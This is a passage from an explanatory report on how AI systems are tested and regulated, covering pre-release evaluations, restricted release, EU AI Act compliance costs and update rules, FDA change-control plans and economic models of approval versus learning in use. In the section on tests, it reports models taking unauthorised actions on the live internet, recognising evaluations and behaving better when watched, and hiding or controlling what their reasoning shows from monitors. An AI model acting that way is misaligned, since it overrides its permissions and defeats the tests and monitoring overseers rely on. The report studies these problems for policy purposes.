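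The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, publishes more of its findings. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result is strong evidence that the models have serious hacking ability, but it does not show how often they would succeed against a company that was defending its network, or how often ordinary customers could get past the safeguards.

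The institute's tests also carry risks. According to Axios, the institute reported that Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the institute had deliberately let it access for the test. A closed simulation is safer but may miss behaviour that depends on access to the real internet.

### Letting a few users in first

A developer can also widen access gradually. In April 2026, Anthropic judged the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview too great for general release. It gave selected organisations access to the model so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. In June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

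Restricted release resembles a field trial in some ways. The partners work on real software and can report problems that laboratory testers would not have thought to look for. They also get time to repair their systems before attackers have similar tools. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was a real advance in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical benefit for finding them was unclear. So even after two months of restricted use, outsiders could not easily tell how much the partners had gained.

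Anthropic chose the partners because it trusted them, so a trial without misuse would provide little evidence of what criminals would do with the same model. Anthropic also decides who takes part and what to publish, whereas a trial under Article 60 of the AI Act needs an authority's approval and a testing plan.

The various checks produce different evidence for different people.

| Check | Evidence | Who sees it |
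|---|---|---|
| EU duties for models with systemic risk | The developer's own evaluations and risk assessment, sometimes with outside tests | The Commission, and the public if the developer publishes a version |
| US voluntary review | Results of classified hacking tests | The government, and developers and researchers with whom it shares them |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests by government researchers | The institute and, where it publishes, everyone |
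| Use by the developer's staff | Failures during real work | The developer |
| Restricted release | Experience of selected organisations | The developer and its partners |

Companies that want to use a model in a product, such as the maker of the ranking tool, see only the published part of this evidence, and almost none of that part concerns CVs.

### When a model recognises the test

All tests before release rely on the model behaving in much the same way afterwards. Carpenter and Ezell noted in 2024 that training might encourage advanced models to behave well in tests but not in use. Researchers have since measured part of this problem.

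In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 records from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on the AUC scale used for the sepsis alert, and people scored 0.92. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now well behind the leading models, so its score is a poor guide to how well current models can tell tests from real use.

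Recognising a test can change what a model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) altered models' written reasoning to make them more or less aware of being tested. The models took fewer hidden, forbidden actions when they were more aware of the test, and more when they were less aware. The situations were artificial and designed to tempt the models, so the results do not show how often such actions occur in ordinary use.

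Researchers often detect this awareness by reading a model's reasoning, which may be getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that leading models increasingly solve difficult problems without visible reasoning, and are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model is unaware of a test just because its reasoning doesn't mention it.

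A model's ability to recognise tests weakens good results much more than bad ones. If a model breaks into a simulated network, it has shown that it can, whether or not it knew the network was fake. But if it refuses every dangerous request, it may have done so only because it recognised the test, as Volkswagen's software recognised the emissions laboratory. Volkswagen's engineers programmed that response on purpose, whereas a model could learn it in training without anyone intending it. This is a separate problem from scores that change with the wording of a request, because testing more wordings would not help if the model recognised all of them as tests.

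Testers can make their tests more like real use, for instance by replaying real conversations, or study the model's internal workings as well as its answers. They can also compare its behaviour before and after release. If a model refused 99% of one kind of dangerous request in the laboratory but only 90% in use, that would be a reason to distrust the laboratory's other results, though the users' requests might have been harder to recognise as dangerous.

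### Evidence from misuse arrives late

Use outside the laboratory gives the most realistic evidence of misuse, but only once people have access to the model. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can look for suspicious requests, close accounts and improve its safeguards. It will notice a fraudster who sends thousands of similar messages sooner than an attacker who splits a plan into harmless-looking questions across several accounts, and it may have no clear evidence of the attacker's plan until the attack happens.

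A developer can reasonably learn from use and correct the model when harms are frequent and limited, such as invented references in students' essays. But if a harm could kill thousands of people, it would be indefensible to wait and measure how often it occurs. The decision on whether to release the model then has to be based on imperfect tests of its abilities, even though these can't show how likely the harm is.

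A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, has even less opportunity to learn from use because it can't see what people do with their copies. If it later discovers a dangerous ability, it can't take those copies back.

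## How does each approach affect the improvement of AI?

When the maker of the ranking tool finds a fault, it can send every customer a corrected version within a day. Regulation can affect whether the company develops the tool, whether it learns of faults, and how soon it can release corrections. Regulation can also affect whether hospitals will buy the tool and whether investors will fund its development.

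The same rule can help AI improve in one way and hinder it in another. For instance, an assessment that delays the first sale by six months may also persuade a cautious hospital to buy. There are good studies of such effects in medical devices and finance, but nobody can yet measure how the AI Act's high-risk rules affect AI companies, because those rules have not started to apply.

### What an assessment costs

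Many cost figures in the debate over the AI Act come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the European Commission ordered while drafting the law. For an average AI system, assumed to cost €170,000 to develop, the study estimates that meeting the planned requirements would cost €29,277, or 17% of the development cost. This includes €10,977 for about 343 hours of staff time at €32 an hour, €500 for data, €5,000 for security tests and €12,800 for a fifth of an employee's time over a year.

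The Commission estimated a much lower cost for the provider, €6,000 to €7,000. It left out the cost of accuracy and robustness, because a company has to make sure its product works anyway, and of human oversight, because the customer pays for that. It then subtracted about a third for other work that companies would do even without the law.

Much larger figures come from the same study, but they cover different things.

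| Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|
| €6,000 to €7,000 | The provider's extra work on one system, according to the Commission |
| €29,277 | All the requirements for one system, if the company did none of the work already |
| €16,800 to €23,000 | An outside examination of one system |
| €193,000 to €330,050 | A new quality management system and certification of one product, for a firm with 100 employees |
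| €216,000 to €319,000 | The same for a firm with 50 employees, plus the first year's upkeep |

The estimates for quality systems are based largely on two interviews with an expert at Philips about medical device rules. Six of the 11 people who gave written feedback at a workshop found these estimates the most realistic. Most experts there thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. The study also leaves out external legal advice and the cost of reaching the market late, which could matter more to a small company than any of the fees.

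DIGITALEUROPE (2026), an industry association, cites the €319,000 as the Commission's figure for a smaller company and adds a further cost of up to €150,000 a year. The €319,000 is for a company that has no quality system and whose product is assessed by a notified body. The €150,000 is about twice the study's estimate of €71,400 a year, most of which is the salary of one full-time employee.

The ranking tool does not need a notified body. Without the outside audits and reviews, a 50-person company's first-year compliance cost is roughly €156,000 to €231,000 by the study's method. That is still about the same as the study's assumed cost of developing the tool.

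According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation included the quality system in his cost estimate. Commission staff called this "misleading" because most companies that make AI already had such systems. That objection is fair for a maker of medical devices, but a young company whose only product is a hiring tool may well have to build a quality system from nothing, and it can't spread the cost over many products as a large company can.

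Missing standards raise the cost further. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) puts the increase at 34%, based on 44 survey responses from companies and other organisations that had signed up to prepare early for the Act. Of those asked about costs, 20% expected an increase of over 80%, 13% expected 50% to 80%, and 27% expected 20% to 50%. The average is 34% only if the rest, who gave no figure, are counted as expecting no increase. Without them it would be about 57%, but a survey this small is weak evidence for either number.

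### First entrants and lighter review

Ariel Dora Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) measured the cost of delay for high-risk medical devices in the United States. The first company to bring a new type of device to the FDA waited 7.2 months (34%) longer for approval than the companies that followed it. Stern estimated that a delay of this length costs at least 7% of the total expense of bringing such a device to market. Small companies were less likely to go first.

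Approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, but they fell after the FDA published guidelines on the evidence it wanted. This suggests that much of the delay came from uncertainty about what evidence to submit and how to judge it, rather than from the time needed to understand new technology. The devices in the study also differed in other ways, so other causes can't all be ruled out.

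The finding probably applies to the first face recognition system or AI medical device of its kind to reach a notified body. It applies less well to the ranking tool, because the company does its own assessment and doesn't have to wait for anyone else. The company still can't be sure what an authority will later accept.

*Regulating the Innovators*, a working paper by Parker Rogers, compares types of medical device that the FDA moved to a lower risk class, with lighter review, to similar types that stayed in their original class. Patenting and the entry of new firms rose substantially in the types that moved, especially among small and inexperienced companies. Serious injuries and deaths from defective devices did not measurably increase. For some types, the rate of reported harm fell, which Rogers attributes partly to companies taking more care once they were more exposed to lawsuits.

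This is some of the best evidence that review before sale can hold back improvement without making products safer. But the FDA chose which devices to move, and it usually had years of experience with them, which no one has with a new kind of AI system. Device makers also had reason to fear lawsuits. Makers of hiring tools would have less, because rejected applicants seldom know that something went wrong, whereas a patient with a broken implant does.

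### What AI companies report

*“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) provides more direct evidence about AI companies. The researchers conducted 15 interviews in September and October 2025 and held a workshop with 15 participants for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. They chose a mix of large and small companies and civil society organisations. The German AI Association, which represents AI companies, supported the study.

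Most interviewees approved of the Act's aims, but companies said it was slowing them down in several ways. Some limited or avoided high-risk products even when this lost them business. Extra checks made development take longer, and investors had become more sceptical. A small legal technology company said its developers now had to go through an additional round of compliance and legal review every time. Jungheinrich, which makes forklift trucks, was less worried about writing the required documents than about keeping them all up to date when something changed.

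Part of this work may add little safety. The bank N26 estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlapped by about 90% with what German banking rules already required. Writing the same risk assessment twice takes engineers' time without improving the product.

One of the companies interviewed, the German recruitment firm Empion, resembles the maker of the ranking tool. It had started early on risk analysis, validation and documentation, which its head of research said were part of excellent engineering practice anyway. She found the requirements feasible, but thought the Act's early risk classifications could seriously impede innovation. She also thought that companies that prepared properly were at a disadvantage as long as no authority was checking the others.

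These are reports and expectations from a small group, and companies that dislike a law have a reason to emphasise its burdens. The interviews also took place before the postponement. They can show how the Act might slow development, but not how often or by how much. Companies' avoidance of high-risk products deserves the most attention, partly because some of the people Renda and colleagues consulted predicted it in 2021. If good developers leave the market for hiring tools and careless ones stay, the tools on sale could get worse even though each has complete documentation.

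### Buyers and investors

The interviews so far suggest that buyers are confused, although supporters of assessment expect it to make them more confident. Hacker and colleagues heard that customers were hesitating to use AI for fear of breaking the law. Tiplu, a medical software company, had seen tenders that required a product to meet all legal requirements that might apply, now and in the future, which no supplier can sensibly promise. Some customers preferred large, well-known suppliers because they assumed these suppliers' products were more likely to comply.

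Some of this may fade once the rules are settled. A hospital that can ask for a declaration of conformity and the accuracy figures in the instructions can judge a tool by more than the supplier's reputation, which could greatly help a small company with a good tool. The effect depends on whether buyers believe the declaration, which sellers of hiring tools write themselves.

Supervised testing can also reassure investors. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) compared firms already in the UK financial regulator's sandbox with those that joined later. After entry, firms raised about 15% more capital, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. The researchers think the sandbox gave investors more information about the firms and reduced uncertainty about regulation. A later version of the paper also found that more of the firms survived and that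 they filed more patents.

A sandbox under the AI Act might have a similar effect, since investors in a small AI company face the same uncertainty. However, the regulator selected the UK firms, and comparing early entrants with later ones only partly addresses the possibility that the best firms applied first. If governments opened sandboxes to everyone, investors would learn less from a company's admission to one. Extra capital also may not improve the AI, since the ranking company could spend it on a larger sales team instead of better training data.

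### When an update needs a new assessment

Once the tool is on sale, the company's main concern is how freely it can change the tool. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning after sale do not count if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical file.

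A company can therefore give itself more freedom to change its system later by planning ahead. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, calls this a strategic choice. A broad initial assessment costs more but covers more later changes, while a narrow one gets the product to market sooner but leaves the company or its customers to deal with new assessments afterwards.

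CERRE's main example is also a tool that ranks job applicants. A retailer buys it for entry-level shop jobs, later uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. These changes are likely to count as a substantial modification if nobody assessed them beforehand. For smaller changes, such as yearly retraining or a lower cut-off for the shortlist, CERRE finds no clear line between maintenance and a new system.

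The Act is also unclear about when a change "affects" compliance. The word could cover only changes that threaten compliance, or any change that makes the evidence in the file out of date, including improvements. The Commission announced guidelines on substantial modification in November 2025, but CERRE still described them as forthcoming in June 2026.

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, proposes a more systematic test. An updated system remains the same system if it has the same function, the same commitments on matters such as accuracy and fairness, and the same overall performance against them. Ferrario applies the test to a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains the system every night for a month and adds fairness rules and a new kind of explanation.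 The hospital's own engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays stable, but the explanations become useless to doctors. Ferrario's test would probably treat the updated system as a new one unless the provider had planned the changes.

The example shows why a stable accuracy figure does not prove that an update was harmless. But requiring a new assessment whenever a system is no longer at the same level is too strict if taken literally, because it would also apply to a system that had become more accurate. A regulator would do better to ask whether the system still meets every minimum it met before.

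### A retrained ranking model

Suppose the software company includes a retraining plan in its first technical file. Every six months, it will retrain the tool on the latest applications for office jobs. It will release the new version only if that version's top twenty includes at least 80% of the applicants whom recruiters would shortlist. The new version must also meet this minimum separately for women, men and people with career breaks.

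| Change | Likely result under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| The new version scores 84% overall and at least 81% in every group | The change was planned, so the company needs no new assessment |
| It scores 86% overall but 74% for people with career breaks | The change falls outside the plan, and releasing it would probably be a substantial modification |
| The company replaces the language model that reads CVs, which the plan does not mention | It depends on whether the swap affects compliance, and a large change in accuracy suggests that it does |
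| A recruiter changes the length of the shortlist within limits the company has tested | The company foresaw the change, so it needs no new assessment |
| The company starts selling the tool for ranking nurses | The intended purpose has changed, so a new assessment is necessary |

The version in the second row has the best overall score, so a company that looked only at the average would release it. Whether the company catches the problem under the plan depends on how many people it tests. With 60 shortlisted people who had career breaks, the margin of error around a score of 80% would be about plus or minus 10 percentage points, so the company could easily mistake 74% for a pass. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 700 people.

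For this tool, even a new assessment only requires the company to repeat its own internal checks. It could finish in days if it had automated its tests and kept its documents in order. A face recognition company that uses a notified body has a heavier burden, because that body must assess any change that could affect compliance. Participants at the workshop for the 2021 study thought that auditing a company's whole quality system would work better with frequent updates than examining each product.

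Internal control also makes the plan a weak safeguard. A careless company could write "periodic retraining to improve performance" and treat almost any change as planned.

Tools sold before the high-risk rules take effect are exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May. If correcting a fault in an older tool requires a significant redesign, the company may find it cheaper to leave the fault in place.

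### Planned changes to medical devices

The United States has a more developed version of the same idea for medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law lets it submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without another submission.

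A plan has three parts. The first describes each intended change, such as retraining a system that reads chest scans so that it also works with a new brand of scanner. The second sets out which data the manufacturer will use to make and check the change, how it will retrain the model, which results the new version must achieve, and how the update will reach hospitals. The third assesses the benefits and risks, including how several changes might interact.

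The device has to keep its intended use. A plan could let the chest system become more accurate at finding one disease, but couldn't let it start diagnosing another. If a new version misses its targets, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Changing the plan generally requires the FDA's agreement too.

Unlike the AI Act's exception for a hiring tool, the FDA process requires someone outside the company to read the plan before the first sale. The FDA reviewer can reject a vague promise to improve performance or ask for separate targets for women and men. The manufacturer does more work at the start but can then improve its product faster.

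Few authorised AI devices so far have a predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer make pre-approved updates without a new review, so there is little evidence on whether these plans lead to better devices. This is partly because the FDA authorised most AI devices before it published its final guidance on the plans in December 2024. The plans best suit gradual improvement, because a manufacturer can describe next year's retraining in detail but not a method that hasn't been invented. A major advance would still need a new review.

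### Slower fixes and outdated evidence

A review delays good updates as well as bad ones. Suppose the tool ranks 50,000 qualified applicants a month, with the same error rates as in the earlier example: 10% for the fifth who have had a career break and 1% for everyone else. It makes 1,400 errors a month, and an update that reduces the rate for people with career breaks to 2% would prevent 800 of them. If a new assessment delays the update by three months, 2,400 qualified applicants receive a low rank that the company already knew how to prevent.

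Suppose the update also raises the error rate for everyone else from 1% to 3%. That adds 800 errors a month, which cancels the benefit. The company might not notice, because it would be concentrating on the group it was trying to help. Users can't see the difference either, and the accuracy figure in the instructions is for the previous version.

The two cases call for a quick check that covers everyone, and a company can run the old and new versions on the same stored applications within days. For an urgent fault, it could release the correction to a few customers first, or switch off the faulty feature while it tests the replacement. A review that takes months is harder to justify for a correction than for a new product, because people keep using the faulty version in the meantime. However, a quick correction can still fail, as when Waymo's corrected software quickly reached its whole fleet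 but did not stop its taxis from passing school buses.

Even a planned and successful update to one product can undermine evidence about others. CERRE describes a hospital with AI systems from different suppliers. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards and sounds the alarm sooner for those the first system rated as high-risk. The first system's supplier retrains it on more recent patients, as its plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But its scores now mean something slightly different, and the maker of the ward system tested its alarms with the old scores. The alarms may get worse even though the ward system hasn't changed.

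Neither supplier's assessment would reveal this fault. The first supplier could warn the hospital before changing the scores, and the hospital could compare the alarms before and after the update. Such faults are a good reason to monitor all the hospital's systems together in use, because an assessor who examines one product at a time can't foresee every combination.

### Getting the results back to the developer

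Using a product leads to improvements only if someone measures what happens, the developer finds out, and the developer then changes the product. Each of these steps can fail. The hospital may never compare interview rates, or may not tell the company what it finds. Even when a developer produces a better version, customers may keep the old one, as many US healthcare organisations did with Epic's first sepsis model.

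The AI Act helps with some of this by requiring providers to monitor their systems and deployers to watch how a system operates and pass relevant information back. But the two may not always get the information they need from each other. Jungheinrich told Hacker and colleagues that a provider can't give its customer all the necessary information because it doesn't know what the customer will use the system for. The customer may not know which results the provider needs. They could settle this in a contract before the sale.

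Data from use can also make a product worse. Recruiters mostly read the applications at the top of the list, so most of the applicants they invite to interview are ones the tool ranked highly. If the company retrains the tool on those decisions, the tool learns to repeat its earlier rankings. If it wrongly ranked a good applicant 140th, the new data won't show the mistake, because nobody read the application. The hospital could prevent this by having recruiters assess a random sample of low-ranked applications without seeing the ranks. This would take up some of the time the tool was supposed to save, but it would give the company the examples it most needs to correct the tool's errors.

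What the company learns will normally improve only its own tool. If it reports the fault to an authority, which then publishes a description, every other maker of hiring tools can test for the same problem. Companies will be reluctant to report faults if competitors can use the reports in sales pitches. An authority could reduce this reluctance by describing the fault and the test that reveals it without naming the company, as long as customers who still have the faulty version hear about it directly.

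## When should approval come first, and when should learning in use?

Keeping a good AI system off the market for a year deprives people of its benefits, but a harmful one can do much more damage in the same time. Economists who have modelled the choice between approval first and learning in use disagree, mostly because they assume different things about how harm spreads and how people discover it. A hypothetical example shows how much those assumptions matter.

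### A two-year example

A company has an AI system that one million people would use for the next two years. There is a 90% chance that the system is safe and worth €100 a year to each user, and a 10% chance that it is harmful and costs each user €2,000 a year.

A regulator could allow a full release and withdraw the system after a year if it proves harmful. The expected result for the first year is 0.9 × €100 million − 0.1 × €2,000 million, or −€110 million. In the second year people use the system only if it is safe, which adds 0.9 × €100 million, or €90 million. The total is −€20 million, which is worse than never releasing the system.

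The regulator could instead require a one-year trial on 1% of users. If the trial reveals the truth, the first year costs €1.1 million (1% of €110 million) and the second again brings in €90 million, for a net gain of €88.9 million.

A third option is to spend the first year assessing the system without exposing anyone to it. Suppose the assessment passes every safe system but catches only half of the harmful ones. The second year then yields 0.9 × €100 million − 0.05 × €2,000 million, a loss of €10 million.

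The result changes if we alter one assumption, so that a harmful system does €5 billion of damage in total as soon as anyone uses it, however few users it has. This could happen if, for example, a single trial user could shut down a country's hospitals with the system. The trial then yields about −€409 million.

| Policy | Harm of €2,000 per user a year | Harm of €5 billion from any exposure |
|---|---|---|
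| Never release | 0 | 0 |
| Full release, withdrawn after a year if harmful | −€20 million | −€320 million |
| One-year trial on 1% of users, then release if safe | +€88.9 million | −€409 million |
| One-year assessment that catches half of harmful systems, then release | −€10 million | −€160 million |

In the last column, the trial has the worst result because it carries the same risk as a full release but brings only a hundredth of the first year's benefit. Only a better assessment could make release worthwhile. If it catches a share c of harmful systems, the expected result in millions of euros is 90 − 500 × (1 − c), which is positive when c is above 82%. An assessment that also failed a fifth of the safe systems would have to catch about 86% of the harmful ones.

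### What drives the reversal

The trial is the better choice in the first case because the harm is proportional to the number of users. Irreversibility alone would not change this. If participants could never stop using a harmful system, they would be harmed for a second year, but the total would fall only to €86.9 million. The trial stops being the better choice when harm spreads beyond its participants.

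The trial also does better because it shows whether a system is harmful. If it caught only half of harmful systems, as the assessment does, it would yield −€11.1 million, slightly worse than the assessment. Testing on real people is better here only if it finds something that laboratory testing misses.

The result also depends on the 10% chance that the system is harmful. With €5 billion at stake, the trial would be worthwhile if that chance were below about 2%. Nobody can measure the chance for a system unlike any before it, so a company and its critics could each choose a figure that supports their view.

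If a laboratory check caught half of harmful systems before the trial, it would reduce the trial's expected harm in the first case from €2 million to €1 million. But each month's delay in releasing a safe system costs an expected €7.5 million, so a check that took more than about four days would cost more than it saved. With €5 billion at stake, the same check would reduce the expected harm by €250 million, which would justify months of delay, although the trial would still lose money.

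### Waiting, or learning by doing

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study how quickly an economy should adopt a technology such as generative AI. The technology makes output grow faster but may eventually cause a disaster, after which some industries can't return to the old technology and keep suffering the damage. Each year without a disaster is evidence that none is coming, so a government learns about the risk by waiting.

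In their illustration, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes an average of 20 years to arrive. By Bayes' rule, the chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. Half of the industries using the technology can't switch back, and a disaster does damage worth one to five times an industry's output. The best plan introduces the technology first in the industries where a disaster would do the least damage and takes about 40 years to reach them all.

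If the technology makes output grow by 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, the best plan takes almost 60 years. Faster growth lengthens the plan because, in the model, a more capable technology also does more damage when things go wrong. The result reverses in industries where the damage is smaller than the technology's output.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on its use could slow them down, but the right tax differs between industries, and a government may not know enough to set it. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a policy they call a regulatory sandbox, which is quite different from the supervised programmes in the AI Act. Their sandbox lets less dangerous industries adopt the technology freely and bars the others until a set date. In their model, some version of this policy is always better than no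 regulation. They see a similar logic in the AI Act's separate treatment of high-risk uses, though the Act lets companies sell high-risk systems after assessing them.

The 40 or 60 years should not be read as a forecast. Acemoglu and Lensman stress the huge uncertainty about the calculation's inputs. They also assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology.

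*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows how much depends on that last assumption, which Gans calls "lab learning". Under the alternative, learning by doing, wider use makes people more likely to discover a harm. If they can also stop using the technology, learning by doing is a reason to adopt it faster. It can justify a release that is expected to lose money at first. In the two-year example, if the chance of harm were 9% instead of 10%, a full release would lose an expected €89 million in the first year and gain an expected €91 million in the second.

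When adoption is irreversible, whether approval or learning in use should come first depends on what the regulator believed beforehand. A regulator who expects the benefits to outweigh the harm should slow adoption to avoid getting stuck with a bad technology. A moderately pessimistic regulator, who would otherwise have kept the technology off the market, may do better to allow limited use and learn from it.

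In Gans's model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of people using the technology. A trial on 1% of users would therefore miss 99% of harmful systems, and the trial in the two-year example would result in a net loss of €109 million. This assumption is too pessimistic for common harms. In a trial with 10,000 people, a fault that affects one user in 100 would appear about 100 times, though one that affects one in 100,000 would probably not appear at all.

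Gans also expects laboratory evidence to be more reliable when a product works much the same way in the laboratory and on the market, as medicines and building materials do, and less reliable when people change their behaviour in response to AI. The AI tutor that Tennessee pupils seldom used fits the second case.

### Mandatory tests joined with liability

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) ask what rules would lead a developer to choose what is best for society. In their model, the developer first decides how novel its system will be, then whether to test it on a small group or release it to everyone. A more novel system is more useful, but its possible harm to others is more uncertain.

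Without regulation, the developer tests too seldom and releases some systems that do more harm than good, because it bears only a small part of the harm. Requiring approval stops the worst releases, but the developer still ignores most of the harm that approved systems do, so it chooses a riskier design than society would want.

In the model, full liability solves the problem because a developer that pays for all the harm has every reason to avoid it. But companies can't pay unlimited sums. Suppose the company in the two-year example earns €80 million a year from its system, and an untested release has a 10% chance of causing €2 billion in harm in the first year. If the company had to pay for all the harm, it would expect to lose €120 million that year. If it could never owe more than that year's revenue, it would expect to earn €72 million. It would then release the system, and its users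 would bear most of any harm.

A mandatory trial removes most of this problem. If the trial shows that the system is harmful, releasing it would bring in €80 million and cost €80 million in compensation, so the company would gain nothing. The trial itself can cause at most €20 million of harm, which the company can afford to compensate. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend combining mandatory testing with liability, and they note that the developer would not need anyone's approval before release. The combination is slightly worse than ideal for systems so similar to existing ones that testing them wastes time.

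This proposal is attractive for harms that a small trial can find, but it depends on strong assumptions. In the model, even the smallest trial reveals the whole harm, and a court can later measure it and charge the right company for it. Guerreiro and colleagues admit that measuring the harm would be very difficult. For the applicant-ranking tool, both detecting the harm and assigning liability are hard, because a small trial can miss a moderate bias and rejected applicants seldom learn of it.

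According to *Three Ceilings* (2026), the Commission formally withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in October 2025, which left claims outside contracts largely to national law. The revised Product Liability Directive, however, makes producers strictly liable for defective software from December 2026, so an injured person does not have to prove negligence. That should help a patient injured by faulty software much more than someone who lost a job offer, because product liability mainly compensates for injury and damaged property.

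### Approval, withdrawal and liability together

Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, model a company that can test a product before release and keep learning afterwards. Testing costs money and gradually shifts the estimated chance that the product is good. The company should abandon the product if that chance falls low enough and release it if the chance rises high enough. After release, evidence keeps arriving without further spending on tests, and the company should withdraw the product if enough of that evidence is bad.

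An unregulated company in the model would release the product at once and never withdraw it, because it earns the same whether the product is good or bad. The law can make the company pay for harm, order it to withdraw the product, or require approval before release. Henry and colleagues find that the best mix of these rules depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the company.

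If the company receives the whole benefit, full liability gives it the right incentives to test, release and withdraw, so no approval is needed. If other people receive much of the benefit, full liability makes the company give up on promising products too early. A vaccine is an extreme case because it also protects people who never bought it. For such products, the best policy in the model is to drop liability and rely on approval and withdrawal. The approval standard should also be lower than would otherwise be ideal, because a strict standard would discourage the company from testing.

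Between these extremes, approval and liability work better together than either does alone. A company that would profit even from a bad product has a reason to keep testing a weak one in the hope that it eventually passes. Liability discourages this because the company would have to pay for any harm the product caused.

Henry and colleagues see this pattern in existing law. Most consumer goods need little approval but expose their makers to liability, while medicines need clinical trials but seldom expose their makers to liability. Aircraft fall in between, with fairly lenient certification and substantial liability. But the existence of a policy does not prove that it works well. US regulators have delegated much of aircraft certification to manufacturers, and one manufacturer approved about 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after certification.

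Employers pay for the ranking tool and get much of its benefit, which in the model is a reason to rely mainly on liability. That conclusion is doubtful here because two of the model's assumptions don't fit the tool. The model assumes that test results are public, but the ranking company can keep most of its results private. It also assumes that a company expects to pay if its product is bad, and a company selling a hiring tool is unlikely to expect that.

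Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026) argue in *Regulation and responsible innovation* that rules that lead regulators to act efficiently after a product's release can also remove the company's reason to look for harm during development. Investigating harm takes staff and money that could otherwise help finish the product. If regulators normally allow products whose harm is unknown, a company that finds harm early is fined and gains nothing. If they ban such products and impose the largest possible fine when harm is known, the company still gains nothing by investigating.

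This is a good argument for a legal duty to test, which Figueroa and colleagues do not include among the regulator's tools. Their model also covers products that companies can't easily modify, such as asbestos. Software companies have more reason to look for faults, because they can often fix them and still sell the product.

### The case for continuous evaluation

The Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica argues in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026) that regulation should focus on what AI systems do in use. People can ask a general system to do almost anything, in any setting, with any connected tool. A regulator would have to anticipate all of this before release, including tools that haven't been invented yet, which Stoica considers practically impossible.

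Stoica wants AI policy to manage risk the way society does with people, through what he calls an AI Safety Management System. Everyone is capable of crime, but society does not imprison everyone as a precaution. It requires basic qualifications for activities such as driving and medicine, then relies on oversight, investigation and holding people responsible for harm.

In industries such as aviation, a safety management system is an organisation's continuing procedure for finding hazards, reducing them, checking the results and learning from incidents. The new UN rules for automated vehicles require one alongside tests and a safety case. Stoica applies the term to public policy and proposes three principles:

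- Independent assessors continually examine how systems behave in use, with tests before release as a baseline.
- Rules address demonstrable harm. Whatever is illegal for a person stays illegal when an AI system does it, but regulation goes no further.
- Duties increase with a system's impact, autonomy and exposure, and companies that monitor honestly, disclose incidents and fix problems quickly get some legal protection.

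For the ranking tool, such a system might work like the interview-rate monitoring that a company could plan under the AI Act, except that an outside evaluator with access to the applications and rankings would check the figures. Stoica's article does not explain who would choose and pay the evaluators.

Stoica is co-founder and executive chairman of Arena, a company that evaluates AI models and could gain customers if the law required continuous evaluation. He also co-founded the software companies Databricks and Anyscale. Fortune lists these roles beside his name in the article it published. These roles are a reason to look closely at who would do the evaluations, but they don't weaken his point that nobody can test every future use.

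But the comparison with people has limits. A fault in the ranking tool can affect applicants at hundreds of employers at once, whereas a dishonest recruiter can mistreat only the applicants at one company. The threat of prison also deters people partly because they care about their future, and an AI system may not care about its own. The law therefore has to influence the company behind the system, which works only if someone detects the harm and the company can pay for it.

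The second principle, that regulation should wait for demonstrable harm, is the weakest. Showing that the ranking tool discriminates requires records that compare many applicants, so a company that keeps no such records may never be regulated. The first principle could solve this by requiring the records from the start, but then regulation would apply before anyone had demonstrated harm.

### When a demand for evidence delays the rules

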